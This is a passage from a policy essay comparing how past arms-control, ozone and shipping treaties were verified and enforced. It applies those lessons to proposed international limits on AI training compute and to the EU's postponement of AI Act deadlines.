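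Downs and colleagues find that enforcement often grew as rules became stricter. Under the old world trade rules, a country could veto a ruling against itself, and members authorised sanctions only once. The deeper trade agreement of the 1990s made approval of retaliation automatic unless every member objected. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, by contrast, was ambitious but had weak checks, and it suffered many violations. Governments could count large ships from outside but had more trouble determining their weight. Two American aircraft carriers came to about 36,000 tons each, against a limit of 33,000, and a Japanese and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by 20%.

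Members of the managerial school argue that states usually break rules because the terms are unclear, because they lack money or skills, or because their economies change unexpectedly. In such cases, they say, punishment does little good and may endanger the rest of the cooperation. This explains the late destruction of chemical weapons and Russia's missed CFC deadline better than deliberate cheating does, and aid helped in the Russian case. But the Soviet biological weapons programme was deliberate cheating, which neither money nor clearer terms would have ended.

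A second reply is that a shallow first step may lead to a deep later one. The economic studies judged the Montreal Protocol by its early cuts, but its final limit for CFCs was zero, and the trade bans gave reluctant countries a reason to join. *Agreements Have a Clock* reports that one of the critics, the economist Scott Barrett, argued in 2003 that environmental treaties work when their terms make joining and complying self-enforcing. Downs and colleagues concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have produced more cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined, but add that governments know much less about how to bring about such changes.

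Zaelke and Higdon (2021), in *The Role of Compliance in the Rule of Law*, argue that combining the two approaches improves compliance more than using either alone. The CFC record supports them, since the parties used both aid and trade bans, but it does not show how much each contributed.

### Pace or checking

The arms and chemical treaties do not line up neatly by pace.

| Limit | Pace | Checks | Penalty | Result |
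|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Steps, later accelerated | National reports, licences, air measurements | Trade bans, mostly on outsiders | Nearly 99% phased out |
| START I | Three steps | Inspections and satellites | The other side may withdraw | Final ceilings met on time |
| New START | One deadline after seven years | The same until 2020, then mainly satellites | The same | Ceilings met in 2018, lapsed in 2026 |
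| Biological Weapons Convention | Ban at once | None | Complaint to the Security Council | Secret Soviet programme for about 17 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Ban at once, destruction in four steps | Permanent inspectorate | Loss of rights, referral to the United Nations | Declared stocks destroyed 11 years late, some later use |

The ban on biological weapons was immediate and had no inspections, so its failure alone does not show which of these was the cause. The ban on chemical weapons was just as immediate but had inspectors, and its members gave up everything they had declared. This suggests that the biological ban failed because it lacked inspections. But biological weapons are also easier to hide, and by the 1990s Russia and the United States were no longer enemies in the way they had been in 1975, so these differences may also help explain the outcomes.

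Oil tankers provide a cleaner comparison, because the two rules that Downs and colleagues describe covered the same industry and the same pollution. From 1954 to 1978, an international agreement limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, where nobody was watching. Discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978, governments instead required tankers to carry separate tanks to keep ballast water from mixing with oil. A port inspector could check the tanks, and a ship without the right certificate could be barred or detained, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Almost every owner complied, although the tanks were expensive and reduced the space for cargo.

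The new rule changed both how compliance was checked and the penalty for violations, so even this case can't separate the effects of the two. It suggests that governments should limit something they can inspect directly and attach a penalty they are willing to use. For AI, chips and their built-in security features are closer to ballast tanks, which inspectors can check in port, while a rule about what a company does with its chips is closer to the discharge limit.

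States also choose the pace themselves. They phased in cuts to missiles and CFCs partly because factories and armed forces could not change immediately. A phased limit may therefore owe its success to negotiators' knowledge of what was feasible rather than to its pace, and the same negotiators might have written a workable immediate ban for an easier subject. Five treaties are too few to settle this, but none of them relied on a slow pace in place of compliance checks for long.

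### Europe moves its own deadline

The European Union has already rescheduled a step in its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and introduced its rules gradually. Bans on a few practices applied from February 2025. Duties for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, were to follow in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, in August 2027.

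On 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these dates, an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). This delayed the first group of duties by 16 months and the second by 12. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. The law also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which apply from December 2026.

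The postponement shows that a step announced years ahead can depend on other work finishing on time. A stepwise compute cap would have the same weakness if its later steps relied on monitoring devices that did not yet exist. Companies can also lobby for a change until the deadline, and those that prepared early gain little if it is postponed. After one postponement, companies have more reason to wait before preparing for the next deadline. The early bans took effect on schedule, but they covered practices that few companies depended on, so they do not prove that prohibitions are generally easier to keep than stepwise limits.

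The European case is weak evidence of whether rival states would comply. The European Union postponed the AI Act by changing its own law through its ordinary procedure, much as a company can end a voluntary pause, and no rival had restrained itself in exchange. Under a treaty between the United States and China, a government that wanted more time would need the other's consent or would have to breach the agreement openly. That could make a step harder to postpone. It could also turn a delay over a missing technical standard into an international dispute, in which each side would have to guess whether the other was late or was buying time for a breakout.

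### Where the comparison with AI fails

The Montreal Protocol's limits on CFCs were easier to accept because chemical companies could sell replacements, so they lost a product but kept many of their customers. AI developers can also substitute better training methods for compute, but these methods lead to the very capabilities that a compute cap is supposed to prevent, so they would make the cap easier to get around.

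The older technologies also changed slowly. A START I ceiling was about as restrictive in 2001 as when the treaty took effect, whereas a fixed cap on training compute allows more capable models as methods improve. Slow change also gave the parties time to find and correct breaches. About six years passed between the start of the rise in CFC-11 emissions and the report that exposed it. In the main example of *Agreements Have a Clock*, a rival has at most a year to respond to a secret AI breach.

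AI limits may differ most from past treaties in how much a state could gain by cheating. An illegal CFC factory earns its owner some money, and 20 warheads above a ceiling of 1,550 would not change the outcome of a nuclear war. Even the Soviet biological weapons programme never produced a lead that left other states unable to respond. If a hidden training run could produce such a lead, compliance with past treaties is a poor guide, because cheating on them never offered that much. If the fear of a decisive lead is exaggerated, the record of past treaties is more relevant, and it favours limits that inspectors can check.

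A pause between the two leading AI powers would differ in one helpful way, because it would involve few rivals with a large shared stake. *Agreements Have a Clock* cites earlier research finding that such rivals cooperate more easily. New START also had both features, until the United States decided that a bargain with Russia alone was no longer enough.
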